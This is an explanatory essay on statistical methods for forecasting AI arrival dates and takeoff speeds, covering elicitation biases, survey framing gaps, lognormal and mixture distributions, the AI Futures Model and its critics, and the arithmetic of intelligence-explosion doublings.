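The strength of the pull is w. Suppose w is 0.3 and a forecaster gives AI a 40% chance of reaching some milestone before 2030.

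| Cases on the list | Equal share for "before 2030" | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030; 2030s; 2040s; 2050s; later or never | 20% | 34% |
| Before 2030; 2030 or later, or never | 50% | 43% |
| 2027 or earlier; 2028; 2029; 2030 or later, or never | 75% | 50.5% |

Her answer varies by more than sixteen points even though her belief doesn't change. The value of w is invented, and Fox and Clemen's results suggest that w would be smaller for someone who knows the field well.

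The Forecasting Research Institute recently gave its panel of AI experts a list of this kind, with descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the project, gives average answers of 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. An equal share among three cases is 33%, so if w were 0.3 here too, the belief behind the 23% would be about 19%. However, the institute had asked what share of the panel would later say that each description matched events most closely, not how probable each one was. A panelist who was 90% sure of moderate progress could still expect a quarter of her colleagues to choose "rapid". The institute corrected its report after readers objected that it had presented the answers as ordinary probabilities.

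### Filling in every bin

People's tendency to spread probability over whatever is listed may also help those whose ranges are too narrow. Haran and colleagues tested a method that divides the whole range of possible answers into bins and asks people to give each bin a probability, with the total adding up to 100%. They then calculated a 90% range from these probabilities and compared it with the ranges people gave when asked directly. A well-calibrated 90% range contains the true answer nine times in ten.

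| What people estimated | Sample | Direct 90% range contained the answer | 90% range from bins contained the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| High temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead | 103 Pittsburgh residents | 74% | 88% |
| High temperature in Washington, DC, a month ahead | 116 online workers | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which 20th-century US presidents were first elected | 334 people in a Pittsburgh laboratory | 54% | 77% |

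The bins brought people close to 90% only in the first experiment. The middles of their ranges were no nearer to the truth in any of the three, so the method helped mainly by making the ranges wider. In the presidents experiment, the average range was 36 years with bins and 18 without. Some of the benefit carried over to direct ranges, which were about 21 years for people who had used the bins first, compared with 16 for people who had not yet seen them.

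The number of bins also affected the width of the ranges. The online workers who had twenty bins gave some probability to 6.4 of them on average, compared with 4.2 for those who had ten. But the twenty bins covered the same total range, so each was half as wide, and the workers' ranges came out narrower. A forecaster who divides this century into decades will therefore probably end up with a wider timeline than one who divides it into five-year periods. The pull towards equal shares could widen even a range that was already right.

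Hu and Simmons (2023) doubt that the method reduces overconfidence. They argue that the earlier experiments had confounds, and they ran ten studies in which people predicted sports results or other people's preferences. Building a full distribution usually made people more overconfident, apparently because it reinforced what they already believed. Hu and Simmons measured confidence in a particular prediction, through ratings, stated likelihoods and bets, while Haran and colleagues measured how often a range contained the answer. Both results could be true, since someone might widen her range and become surer of her favourite outcome. The range matters more for AI timelines, which favours using bins, but the case for them is weaker than it looked in 2010.

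### All tasks or all occupations

The largest known gap of this kind in AI forecasting comes from surveys by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports predictions collected from 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The survey asked some of them when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of this happening by 2027 for all tasks and by 2037 for all occupations. The dates for a 50% chance were 69 years apart, and both earlier surveys had found similar gaps.

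| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical across surveys, so the rows are comparable. The date for all tasks moved by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, while changing "tasks" to "occupations" moved the date by five times as much.

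It is hard to find a real difference between the milestones that would explain why respondents expected the second to come later. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the second milestone should come no later than the first. Respondents may have thought that a job involves more than its separate tasks, such as judging which one to do next, but that judgment is arguably a task as well. They may also have expected employers and customers to be slow to accept machines, but both questions told them to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

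Grace and colleagues point to two other differences between the questions. One is that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That changes what is being forecast, but probably not by enough to explain the gap between the answers. Someone who saw a 20% chance of a disruption that permanently ruled out automation would lower their forecast for 2047 from 50% to 40%, a much smaller change than delaying the 50% date until 2116.

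The other difference looks more important. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider several specific ones, including truck driver and surgeon, and to think of a job that would be among the last to go. In support theory's terms, this lists specific cases of the opposite outcome, in which some occupation still resists automation. Respondents did no such preparation before the question about all tasks. Framing therefore probably explains most of the gap, though the surveys can't separate the effect of the preparation from that of the word "occupation". An experiment could separate them by giving some respondents the occupations question on its own.

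There is a smaller inconsistency between the 2023 survey and the December 2024 survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median among more than 1,000 researchers in the later survey was about 2054 for AI solving a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize each. Todd writes that AI seems to have done so in September 2026. The 2054 date is seven years later than the 2023 survey's median of 2047 for every task, although proving theorems is one of those tasks. The two dates don't strictly contradict each other, because they come from different surveys and machines could outperform mathematicians without solving a problem that hard. But they fit the pattern, since asking about one hard task produced a later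 date than asking about all tasks at once.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight. This gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Much of that range comes from disagreement among the researchers surveyed. The middle half of them gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for full automation by 2048.

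### Asking twice

A forecaster can offset the pull towards equal shares by estimating the same probability with two lists that bias it in opposite directions, then averaging the results. For a date, one list can divide the early years finely and the other the late years. In the invented example, the estimates from those lists were 50.5% and 34%, which average to about 42%, close to the 40% she believes. Averaging helps much less when both estimates are biased in the same direction. For example, those from the yes-or-no question and the list with fine early years average to 47%.

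Solving the model for her belief would give exactly 40%. The two answers differ by 16.5 points and the equal shares differ by 55, so w is 0.3. This calculation can magnify the noise in real answers, so a plain average is safer for one person's estimates. Clemen and Ulu suggest subtraction as another correction. If she judges "before 2030" and "before 2035" as separate yes-or-no questions, both answers contain the same pull towards one half, which cancels when she subtracts the first from the second to get the probability of 2030 to 2034. The result is still only 1 − w times the probability she believes, but the same is true of every other period in the middle of the range, so their relative sizes are correct.

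The second list adds little information if a forecaster remembers her first answers and makes the new ones match. She could leave a week between the lists, or a group could give each list to half its members. AI Impacts' surveys also divided respondents, so different researchers answered the two questions.

The remainder on any list is easy to underestimate. In the car experiment, people's estimates of it were about a third of what they should have been. That ratio comes from one diagram about cars, so it doesn't justify tripling every remainder, but it is a reason to name a few of the contents before choosing a number. For example, "something else" could become "something else, including a war or an international ban". Naming the contents may inflate the estimate in turn, so it is worth making an estimate with each version and averaging the two.

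Averaging the estimates makes sense only if both lists describe the same event. The answers for tasks and occupations, for example, are decades apart. If such answers rest on different milestones or assumptions, they are separate forecasts, and the forecaster should publish both, each with the exact question it answers.

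## Building a distribution over arrival dates

Lists and bins give a forecaster only a few probabilities, such as a 20% chance that AI reaches some milestone within five years. To turn them into a full distribution, she needs a rule for the years between those points and for the distant years, which she has probably thought about least. The standard rules range from a single number to a computer simulation with dozens of parameters. Different rules can give the same median but tails that differ by decades.

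### The same chance every year

The simplest rule is a constant hazard rate, h. The survival probability after t years is then

S(t) = (1 − h)^t

A constant hazard rate of 5.6% a year gives a median wait of 12 years, a 25% chance of arrival within five years, and an 80% interval from 1.8 to 40 years. The forecaster can't adjust the width of that interval separately from the median, because under any small constant rate the 90th percentile is about 22 times the 10th.

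This rule suits an event that could happen on any day without a visible build-up, such as a breakthrough in a field that lacks one crucial idea. It suits AI less well because companies keep adding computing power and researchers, which should change the chance from year to year. The rule also makes the coming year the most likely single year, even when the median is fifty years away.

### An unknown chance every year

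A forecaster who doesn't know the hazard rate can average the survival curves for several possible rates, weighting each by its probability:

S(t) = w₁(1 − h₁)^t + w₂(1 − h₂)^t + …

Suppose she thinks the rate is equally likely to be 15% or 2%. Her median wait is about ten years and her 90th percentile is 80 years, whereas a constant rate with the same median has a 90th percentile of 34 years. Her chance for the coming year starts at 8.5%. If ten years pass without the event, it falls to 4.5%, although neither possible rate has changed, because the long wait is evidence for the lower one. (This also makes slow projects more promising than the average rate suggests.)

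She can also spread her belief over every positive rate. If she uses a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities, the average has a simple form:

S(t) = (1 + t/b)^(−a)

The hazard rate at time t is about a/(b + t), so it can only fall. This is the weak point for AI, because there is a good case that the chance per year is rising while companies are still scaling up. A forecaster who believes this needs a distribution whose hazard rate can rise before it falls.

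### A lognormal, fitted to Ord's forecast

The lognormal distribution has that property. It assumes that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve:

P(T ≤ t) = Φ(ln(t/m) / σ)

Here T is the wait, m is its median, σ is the standard deviation of its logarithm, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The usual justification for using a bell curve for the logarithm of T is that a wait is a distance divided by a speed, and each of those is a product of other uncertain quantities. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and the sum of many independent terms tends towards a bell curve.

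Toby Ord's own forecast makes a good test. In his March 2026 essay for Forethought, he gave transformative AI a median of 2038, 12 years away, and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. In a lognormal, the 10th percentile is m × e^(−1.2816σ) and the 90th is m × e^(1.2816σ), so each half of his interval implies a value of σ:

- lower half: σ = ln(12/3) / 1.2816 = 1.08
- upper half: σ = ln(100/12) / 1.2816 = 1.65

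The lower σ gives a 21% chance of arrival within five years, which matches the "1 in 5" Ord uses elsewhere in the essay. But it gives only a 2.5% chance of a wait longer than a century, while Ord gives 10%. His tail is therefore heavier than a lognormal's, and no single σ can match both halves of his distribution.

| Distribution with a 12-year median | 10th percentile | Chance within five years | 90th percentile |
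|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's forecast | 3 years | about 20% | 100 years |
| Constant hazard, 5.6% a year | 1.8 years | 25% | 40 years |
| Unknown hazard, a = 1.07 and b = 13.2 | 1.4 years | 29% | 100 years |
| Lognormal, σ = 1.08 | 3 years | 21% | 48 years |
| Lognormal, σ = 1.65 | 1.4 years | 30% | 100 years |

The two rows that match Ord's tail put far too much probability on the next few years. Joining the lower half of one lognormal to the upper half of the other would reproduce his percentiles, but the probability per year would drop by about a third at exactly 2038, for no reason.

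### Mixing several distributions

A mixture can match both halves without the jump. It extends the averaging of two colleagues' forecasts to any number of distributions, with any weights:

F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + …

F(t) is the chance of arrival by time t, and the weights add up to one. Suppose a forecaster gives 65% to the view that current methods are enough, with a lognormal wait of median 8 years and σ of 0.9. She gives the other 35% to the view that something important is missing, with a median of 45 years and σ of 1.3. The mixture gives a 10% chance of arrival by 3 years, 21% by 5, 49% by 12 and 90% by 100, all within about a percentage point of Ord's figures. Ord didn't build his forecast this way, and other mixtures would fit as well. But the example shows that ordinary doubt about which of two views is true can produce a very heavy tail, without an exotic formula.

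A mixture distribution averages the probabilities from several experts, computer models or hypotheses. Averaging their dates gives a different result. If one expert's 80% interval is 2028 to 2032 and another's is 2048 to 2052, averaging the dates gives 2038 to 2042, which both experts think very unlikely. The mixture keeps both ranges and puts little probability between them.

That example has two peaks, but mixtures of AI forecasts rarely do. Ord points out that Daniel Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra answered the same question in 2023 with distributions of the same shape, "just stretched differently". Stretching a distribution over three times as many years leaves each year with a third of the probability. Forecasts of early arrival therefore add a tall, narrow hump to the mixture, while later forecasts add a low, wide one that mostly lengthens the tail. In the mixture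 fitted to Ord's figures, the early component's peak is about ten times as high as the late one's. The mixture peaks about three and a half years out, although its median is 12 years out. A mixture has two peaks only if its components are narrow and far apart, and adding experts with views in between tends to fill the gap. A mixture of constant hazard rates declines from the start, so its most likely year is always the next one.

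None of these formulas gives any probability to "never" unless the forecaster adds it. If q is the chance that the milestone never arrives, and G(t) is the chance that it arrives by time t supposing it arrives at all, then

F(t) = (1 − q) × G(t)

Ord's upper limit of 100 years leaves 10% for both later dates and "never", so his probability of "never" can be at most 10%. A forecaster who gives "never" more than 10% has no 90th percentile, so her 80% interval has no upper end. She should say so, because a chart that stops at 2100 can make "never" look the same as "in 2150".

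### Simulating the causes

All the distributions so far describe the wait without explaining it. A causal model instead simulates what drives AI progress and records when the milestone arrives. The best-known example is the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025 to forecast Automated Coder and later milestones. Up to Automated Coder, it works roughly like this:

1. The forecaster enters a path for the leading AI company's computing power and another for its human research staff. Both grow more slowly in later years.
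2. The model measures AI capability by effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If better methods halve the computing power needed to train an equally good system, effective compute doubles.
3. The forecaster sets the finishing line. The evaluation group METR estimates the time horizon of AI systems, meaning the length of coding task, in human working time, that they complete with a given reliability. The forecaster guesses what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, and the model extrapolates the trend to find the effective compute at which AI would reach it.
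4. The model runs a feedback loop. As effective compute grows, AI takes over a larger share of coding. More coding labour and more computing power allow more experiments. "Research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, determines how much each one yields. The results make the software more efficient, which raises effective compute again, although each improvement is harder to find than the last.
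5. The program records the date on which effective compute crosses the finishing line. It then draws new values for the uncertain parameters from distributions that the forecaster has specified, and runs everything again.

Monte Carlo simulation builds the distribution from the dates recorded in many runs. The runs continue past Automated Coder to simulate takeoff.

The width of the distribution depends on whether the program draws the parameters independently. Suppose two parameters each add a standard deviation of 0.5 to the logarithm of the wait. Their combined standard deviation is 1.0 if they always move together, but 0.71 if they are independent, because a slow value of one then often offsets a fast value of the other. The AI Futures Project linked some of its parameters, such as those for how fast AI improves at coding and at research taste.

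Its forecasters adjusted the model's output to reach their final views. Eli Lifland's median was about a year and a half later than the model's, partly because the model leaves out shortages of training data. He moved the 90th percentile much further, from 2062 to 2085, based on his judgement of what the simulation might have missed. Kokotajlo pushed the model's dates back by a year and then added some probability at both ends.

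### Which parameters create the width

A modeller can find out which parameters matter by varying each one across its plausible range while holding the others fixed. The parameter that stood out in the December 2025 model controls whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less effort than the one before. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), it could move the arrival of Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The present doubling time and the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs were also important.

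Thomas Kwa, who wrote the METR note, thought time horizon was too poorly defined to settle that parameter, and built a model without it. His has 8 parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33. The share of AI research that AI can automate is

f = 1 / (1 + (E½/E)^v)

where E is effective compute, E½ is the level at which AI can automate half the work, and v sets how quickly the share rises. He drew each underlying assumption independently, and the median simulation passed 99% automation in 2032. The largest effects on the date came from v and from how quickly software improvements become harder to find.

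Kwa's range for v shows how a causal model can turn a huge uncertainty into a modest one. Going from 50% to 99% automation takes about a thousand times more effective compute at one end of the range and about 240 million times more at the other. But Kwa starts with software efficiency growing fivefold a year and computing power growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows thirteenfold. At that pace, the two requirements are 2.7 and 7.5 years away. A wait of this kind is

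T = ln(effective compute needed / effective compute now) / growth rate

so fast growth squeezes even a very uncertain requirement into a few years. If growth fell to a fifth of that rate on the logarithmic scale, the same two requirements would be 13 and 38 years away. Much of the right tail in a causal model therefore comes from the chance that growth slows.

Kwa's note leaves out most of that chance. He writes that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress "hits a wall" or people slow it deliberately. Most of the late dates fall under those exceptions. His simulations are better read as one component of a mixture, covering uninterrupted progress, and a forecaster needs to add her own component for the case where progress stalls. Kwa puts little weight on the exact dates because he spent only about 15 hours on the project.

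The two models also differ on whether complete automation is possible. In Kwa's model, automation approaches 100% without reaching it, so the model can give a date for 99% automation but not for complete automation. In the AI Futures Model, the curve for coding levels off at 105% by default, so AI automates all coding once effective compute is high enough. METR calls 105% somewhat arbitrary. The reasoning behind it is that AI will eventually do every coding task better than people, but the forecaster assumes this before running the model, so the results aren't evidence for it.

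### When an assumed curve decides the date

The time-horizon parameter had already caused a dispute over an earlier model, which the AI Futures Project published with *AI 2027*. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal argued that the model's dates came more from its assumed curves than from any data.

The curve in question is easy to write down. If the first doubling of the time horizon takes τ months, and each later doubling takes d times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

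τ(1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

When d is 1, growth is exponential and n doublings take nτ months. When d is below 1, growth is faster than exponential, and the time horizon becomes infinite after τ/(1 − d) months. The next table uses a τ of five months and 15 doublings, which would raise a time horizon from one hour to about 16 working years.

| d | Time for 15 doublings | Time until the horizon is infinite |
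|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3.3 years | 4.2 years |
| 0.92 | 3.7 years | 5.2 years |
| 1.00 | 6.3 years | never |
| 1.05 | 9.0 years | never |

The original model gave 45% of its weight to faster-than-exponential growth, and in that case it fixed d at 0.9. The time until an infinite horizon, τ/(1 − d), doesn't depend on the present horizon, so, as titotal complained, the date would be the same whether AI could now handle tasks of 15 minutes or of 15 nanoseconds. Titotal also fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's eleven data points. Both fitted about equally well, but one reached an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Six curves, each with some argument behind it, put superhuman coding anywhere from less than a year away to never.

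AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* agrees that many curves fit the past data but defends faster-than-exponential growth. It argues that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. It also argues that later doublings should come more easily because long tasks mostly draw on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes. In reply to the objection about nanosecond time horizons, it says that anyone who lowers the present time horizon should also lengthen the present doubling time, which shifts the whole curve later.

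The argument from infinity is a good reason to expect the curve to bend eventually, but the arrival date depends on when it bends, which the argument doesn't establish. Lifland tested his intuitions by estimating how much easier long doublings are than short ones. Comparing hours with weeks implied a d of about 0.93, while comparing weeks with years implied about 0.7, so no single constant d fits both estimates. He looked for a better curve that was equally simple, didn't find one, and used a median d of 0.92 in the December 2025 model, this time with a distribution around it.

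The critique also led the group to find a bug. The code estimated how much AI would speed up research as the factor rose from 1.1 at present to 8.5 when a superhuman coder arrived. Halfway there, it used the geometric mean of those two numbers, 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of the gains alone, 0.1 and 7.5, and add one, which gives 1.87. Fixing this moved the median nine months later. All the corrections that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, prompted, plus a few of the group's own, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The group paid each critic $500 and added a disclaimer that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement.

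Those 27 months are a rough measure of model error, because no news about AI caused them. Drawing parameters at random can't account for this error, since every draw runs through the same faulty code. The December 2025 model again put full coding automation later, this time by three to five years compared with the previous model. The group attributed more of its change of view to better modelling than to new evidence.

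The two sides disagreed most about how people should act given this uncertainty. Titotal thinks people should not base life decisions on models with so little empirical support, and should look for plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied in the AI Futures Project response that "extreme uncertainty" doesn't specify a distribution. It could mean an equal chance of AGI in each of the next thousand years, or some weight on the short timelines common among AI company staff, and these call for very different plans. He is right that someone deciding whether to start law school is relying on some forecast, stated or not. That is a reason to use a forecast, but it doesn't show that any one model's spread is the right width. A forecaster can answer titotal's objection by giving weight to several curves instead of choosing one.

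### From task length to uplift and revenue

By 2026, time horizons were also becoming harder to measure. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) notes that the results grew more sensitive to the choice of analysis as AI systems came close to completing all the test tasks. Correcting one mistake lowered recent systems' time horizons, at 50% reliability, by up to 20%. That is at most about a third of a doubling, or less than two months of progress if the horizon doubles every five months. A correction of this size mattered far less to a forecaster than uncertainty about the curve's future shape.

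In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues reduced the role of time horizons and added two other ways to set the finishing line. Their favourite is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of software engineers at AI companies. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially, so the wait for Automated Coder is

D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

where u is the uplift now, U is the uplift at Automated Coder and D is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months, which give a wait of 21 months and a date of May 2028. Changing one figure at a time shows how much each matters.

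| Change to Kokotajlo's figures | Date for Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4, as in a survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study | May 2029 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 10 months | early 2030 |
| Required uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

All these dates fall within about two and a half years, compared with the two-decade range that the time-horizon parameter could produce. The required uplift, which is the hardest parameter to know, makes little difference to the date. But the range is narrow partly because every row assumes steady exponential growth, and the evidence for the growth rate is thin. Much of it consists of AI company employees' estimates of their own speed-up. Kokotajlo expects them to exaggerate but argues that this distorts the growth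 rate only if the exaggeration is getting worse.

The other new method extrapolates revenue. The leading AI developer's annualized revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The forecasters extended that relationship and guessed how much revenue a company would have when it reached Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to observe, but it depends on prices and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers, as well as on capability.

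Each forecaster then weighted the three methods and mixed the results, giving uplift the most weight. For Kokotajlo, all three gave nearly the same date, so he was slightly more confident than the mixture implied. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because the methods differ only in how they set the endpoint and share the rest of the model, and one person chose the parameters for all three. The forecasters acknowledged that they might have leaned towards their existing views without noticing, and that Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift figures. Lifland used the same three methods, but his 90th percentile was forty years later than Kokotajlo's.

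### When a year passes without the event

Every distribution over dates also implies how the forecast should change if nothing happens. Once s years have gone by, the forecaster removes the probability she had given to them and scales up the rest:

P(T ≤ t | T > s) = (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast for AI that matches top experts gave a 28% chance of arrival by January 2029. If such AI had not arrived by then, and he had learned nothing else, his probability of arrival by January 2033 would fall from 63% to 49%, and by January 2037 from 76% to 67%. His median would move from 2030 to early 2033, so the median wait would still be about four years, as it was when he made the forecast.

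How the median wait changes depends on the distribution's tail. Each column of the next table starts with a median of 12 years. The last column joins the two lognormal halves that match Ord's percentiles.

| Years passed without the event | Constant hazard | Unknown hazard | Lognormal, σ = 1.08 | Fit to Ord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 12 | 13 | 11 | 11 |
| 5 | 12 | 17 | 11 | 14 |
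| 12 | 12 | 23 | 13 | 25 |

Someone with Ord's forecast who reached 2038 without transformative AI should expect to wait another 25 years. Her original distribution already implied this, so she would not be changing her forecast to avoid admitting an error. The probability that transformative AI never arrives would also grow. If she had put it at 5%, it would be 10% once the dates holding half of her total probability had passed.

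A single year without the event, by contrast, should barely change a wide forecast. The fit to Ord gives the first year only a 1% chance, so if the event doesn't happen that year, the median date moves about three months later. News about AI can easily outweigh that shift. In early 2026, according to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 within three months, even though the milestone had not arrived. The heading of the project's 10 November 2026 update was "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

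## Building a distribution over takeoff speeds

Once AI can do AI research, it may speed up its own improvement. If each advance comes sooner than the last, the result is an intelligence explosion, and AI could go from automating research to surpassing people at everything within months. If advances keep getting harder instead, the same progress could take decades. A takeoff forecast has to cover both possibilities, and there is less evidence to base it on than there is for a timeline forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he trusted the AI Futures Model less on takeoff speed than on arrival dates, although he knew of no better model of takeoff.

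### Durations from months to decades

In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how long AI would take to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. They assumed that the coder arrived in March 2027 and that computing power for training stopped growing. Their median estimate was 13 months (April 2028), with an 80% interval from three months (June 2027) to more than 70 years (after 2100).

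On a linear scale covering that range, the faster half of the distribution would fill less than a fiftieth of the axis. A logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal ratios, so the step from three months to one year is as wide as the step from one year to four. It also suits decisions that depend on takeoff speed. A government that needs a year to pass a law can respond during a two-year takeoff but not during a three-month one, while the difference between 20 and 22 years hardly matters.

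The lognormal distribution is a natural first choice on this scale. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates the time between AI that could automate 20% of AI research and AI that could automate all of it. It gives about a 10% chance that this would take less than one year, 30% less than three years, and 70% less than ten. A lognormal with a median of 5.5 years and a σ of 1.15 matches the last two figures and comes close to the first, at 7%.

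Davidson's estimates for the whole economy implied a faster takeoff, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 80% for the same three durations. In that version, takeoff begins when AI could do 20% of all cognitive tasks. He expected AI to automate AI research earlier than most other work, so progress would already have sped up by then. Starting from this point cuts the median from about five and a half years to three, even though both takeoffs end with full automation.

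A logarithmic scale can't include zero, so it can't represent the chance that one system reaches two milestones at once. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher, and used a lognormal distribution over the time between the two milestones for the other 85%. A forecaster who fits a single lognormal to everything would lose that 15% or spread it over durations of a few days.

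### When one doubling speeds up the next

Suppose AI has taken over all AI research, and the efficiency of its software has just doubled. The same chips can now do more research each month, by a factor of 2^a. But the easiest ideas have gone, so the next doubling needs more research than the last one did, by a factor of 2^b. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(b − a) times as long as the last. With g = a − b, that is

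time for the next doubling = 2^(−g) × time for the last one

The threshold for an intelligence explosion is g = 0. Each doubling is quicker than the last if g is positive, while progress slows but doesn't stop if g is negative.

Small differences can determine which side of the threshold AI is on. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) assumes for simplicity that research labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so software progress rises with the square root of labour. If doubling software efficiency doubles the AI labour available without allowing more experiments, research speeds up by a factor of 1.41, and a is 0.5. Then g is 0.05 if the next doubling needs 1.37 times as much research as the last, and −0.05 if it needs 1.46 times as much. Distinguishing these two cases would require very precise data.

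The formula already used for time horizons, with d equal to 2^(−g), gives the total time for n doublings. The next table shows that total as a multiple of the time the first doubling takes.

| g | 10 doublings (about a thousandfold) | 30 doublings (about a billionfold) | 100 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.8 | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| 0.05 | 8.6 | 19 | 28 |
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| −0.05 | 11.7 | 52 | 879 |
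| −0.2 | 20 | 424 | about 7 million |

If the first doubling takes three months, the first ten doublings take 26 months at a g of 0.05 and 35 months at a g of −0.05. A hundred doublings take seven years at 0.05 and 220 years at −0.05. The sign of g therefore greatly affects how far AI gets within a human lifetime, but it changes the time taken by the first ten doublings by only nine months.

To build a distribution from this, a forecaster needs a range for the length of the first doubling as well as for g. Suppose g follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, which makes an explosion as likely as not. If the first doubling is certain to take three months, the 80% interval for ten doublings is 21 to 46 months. If the first doubling instead has a median of three months and an 80% interval of one and a half to six months, the interval for all ten widens to roughly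 14 months to five and a half years. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about the first doubling. For planning the early part of takeoff, the speed of research when AI takes it over therefore matters more than whether g is slightly positive or negative.

### Limits from experiments, training and chips

The formula lets progress accelerate without end when g is positive, which can't happen. One likely limit is the supply of computing power for experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, finds it plausible that this supply caps the speed of AI progress at several times today's pace. Such a cap mostly affects the later stages. Suppose g is 0.2 but research can never go more than twice as fast as it did at the start of takeoff. Ten doublings then take 6.4 times as long as the first, instead of 5.8 without the cap, and thirty take 16 times as long instead of 7.6.

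Another obstacle to very short takeoffs is that developers must train a new system before they can use most improvements. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, note that training from scratch takes months and that improving algorithms often requires expensive experiments. They find possible workarounds for both and conclude that a runaway loop could still happen. The AI Futures Model left out retraining time until August 2026, when Lifland and colleagues added it. This change made the model's forecast takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

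Leaving out chips, by contrast, makes slow takeoffs look too likely. With a g of −0.2 and a first doubling of three months, the thirtieth doubling of software efficiency takes about 14 years. But if computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, as in Thomas Kwa's model, effective compute still doubles at least every nine months. AI may also speed up the growth of computing power. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe feedback loops in which AI designs better chips and builds more of them, as well as improving software. They expect the loops that involve hardware to start more gradually, but think these could eventually become very fast.

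A forecaster can allow for such omissions without rebuilding the model. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead thought that automated hardware research, which his model didn't include, would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely. He therefore gave each simulation a maximum takeoff length, chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years and no maximum. This halved the chance of a takeoff longer than five years and quartered the chance of one longer than ten. He also worried that real research has delays that an idealised model leaves out, so he made takeoff last at least six months in a random quarter of his simulations. The two changes trimmed opposite tails for different reasons, and he could revise either one separately.

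### Published takeoff distributions

These forecasts use different milestones, so their durations are not directly comparable. Lifland's row gives his own view after he adjusted the model's results.

| Forecast | From and to | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI that could automate 20% of AI research, to AI that could automate all of it | 10% under 1 year, 30% under 3, 70% under 10 |
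| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder in March 2027, to superintelligence | Median 13 months; 80% interval from 3 months to over 70 years |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder, to superintelligence | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 |

Davidson's 2023 framework calculated the length of takeoff as a distance divided by a speed. His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. He expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff, and perhaps a hundredfold. Takeoff would last 5.7 years at fivefold growth and two years at hundredfold growth.

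The size of the gap between 20% and 100% was very uncertain. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and a model three times larger, trained on three times as much data, needs only about ten times the computing power. If the gap is that small, takeoff at the same two rates lasts 17 months or six months. But Davidson also gave a good reason to expect a larger gap, since AI has big advantages at some tasks and not at others. Machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive work people did in 1700, most of it connected with farming, by methods that came nowhere near automating the rest.

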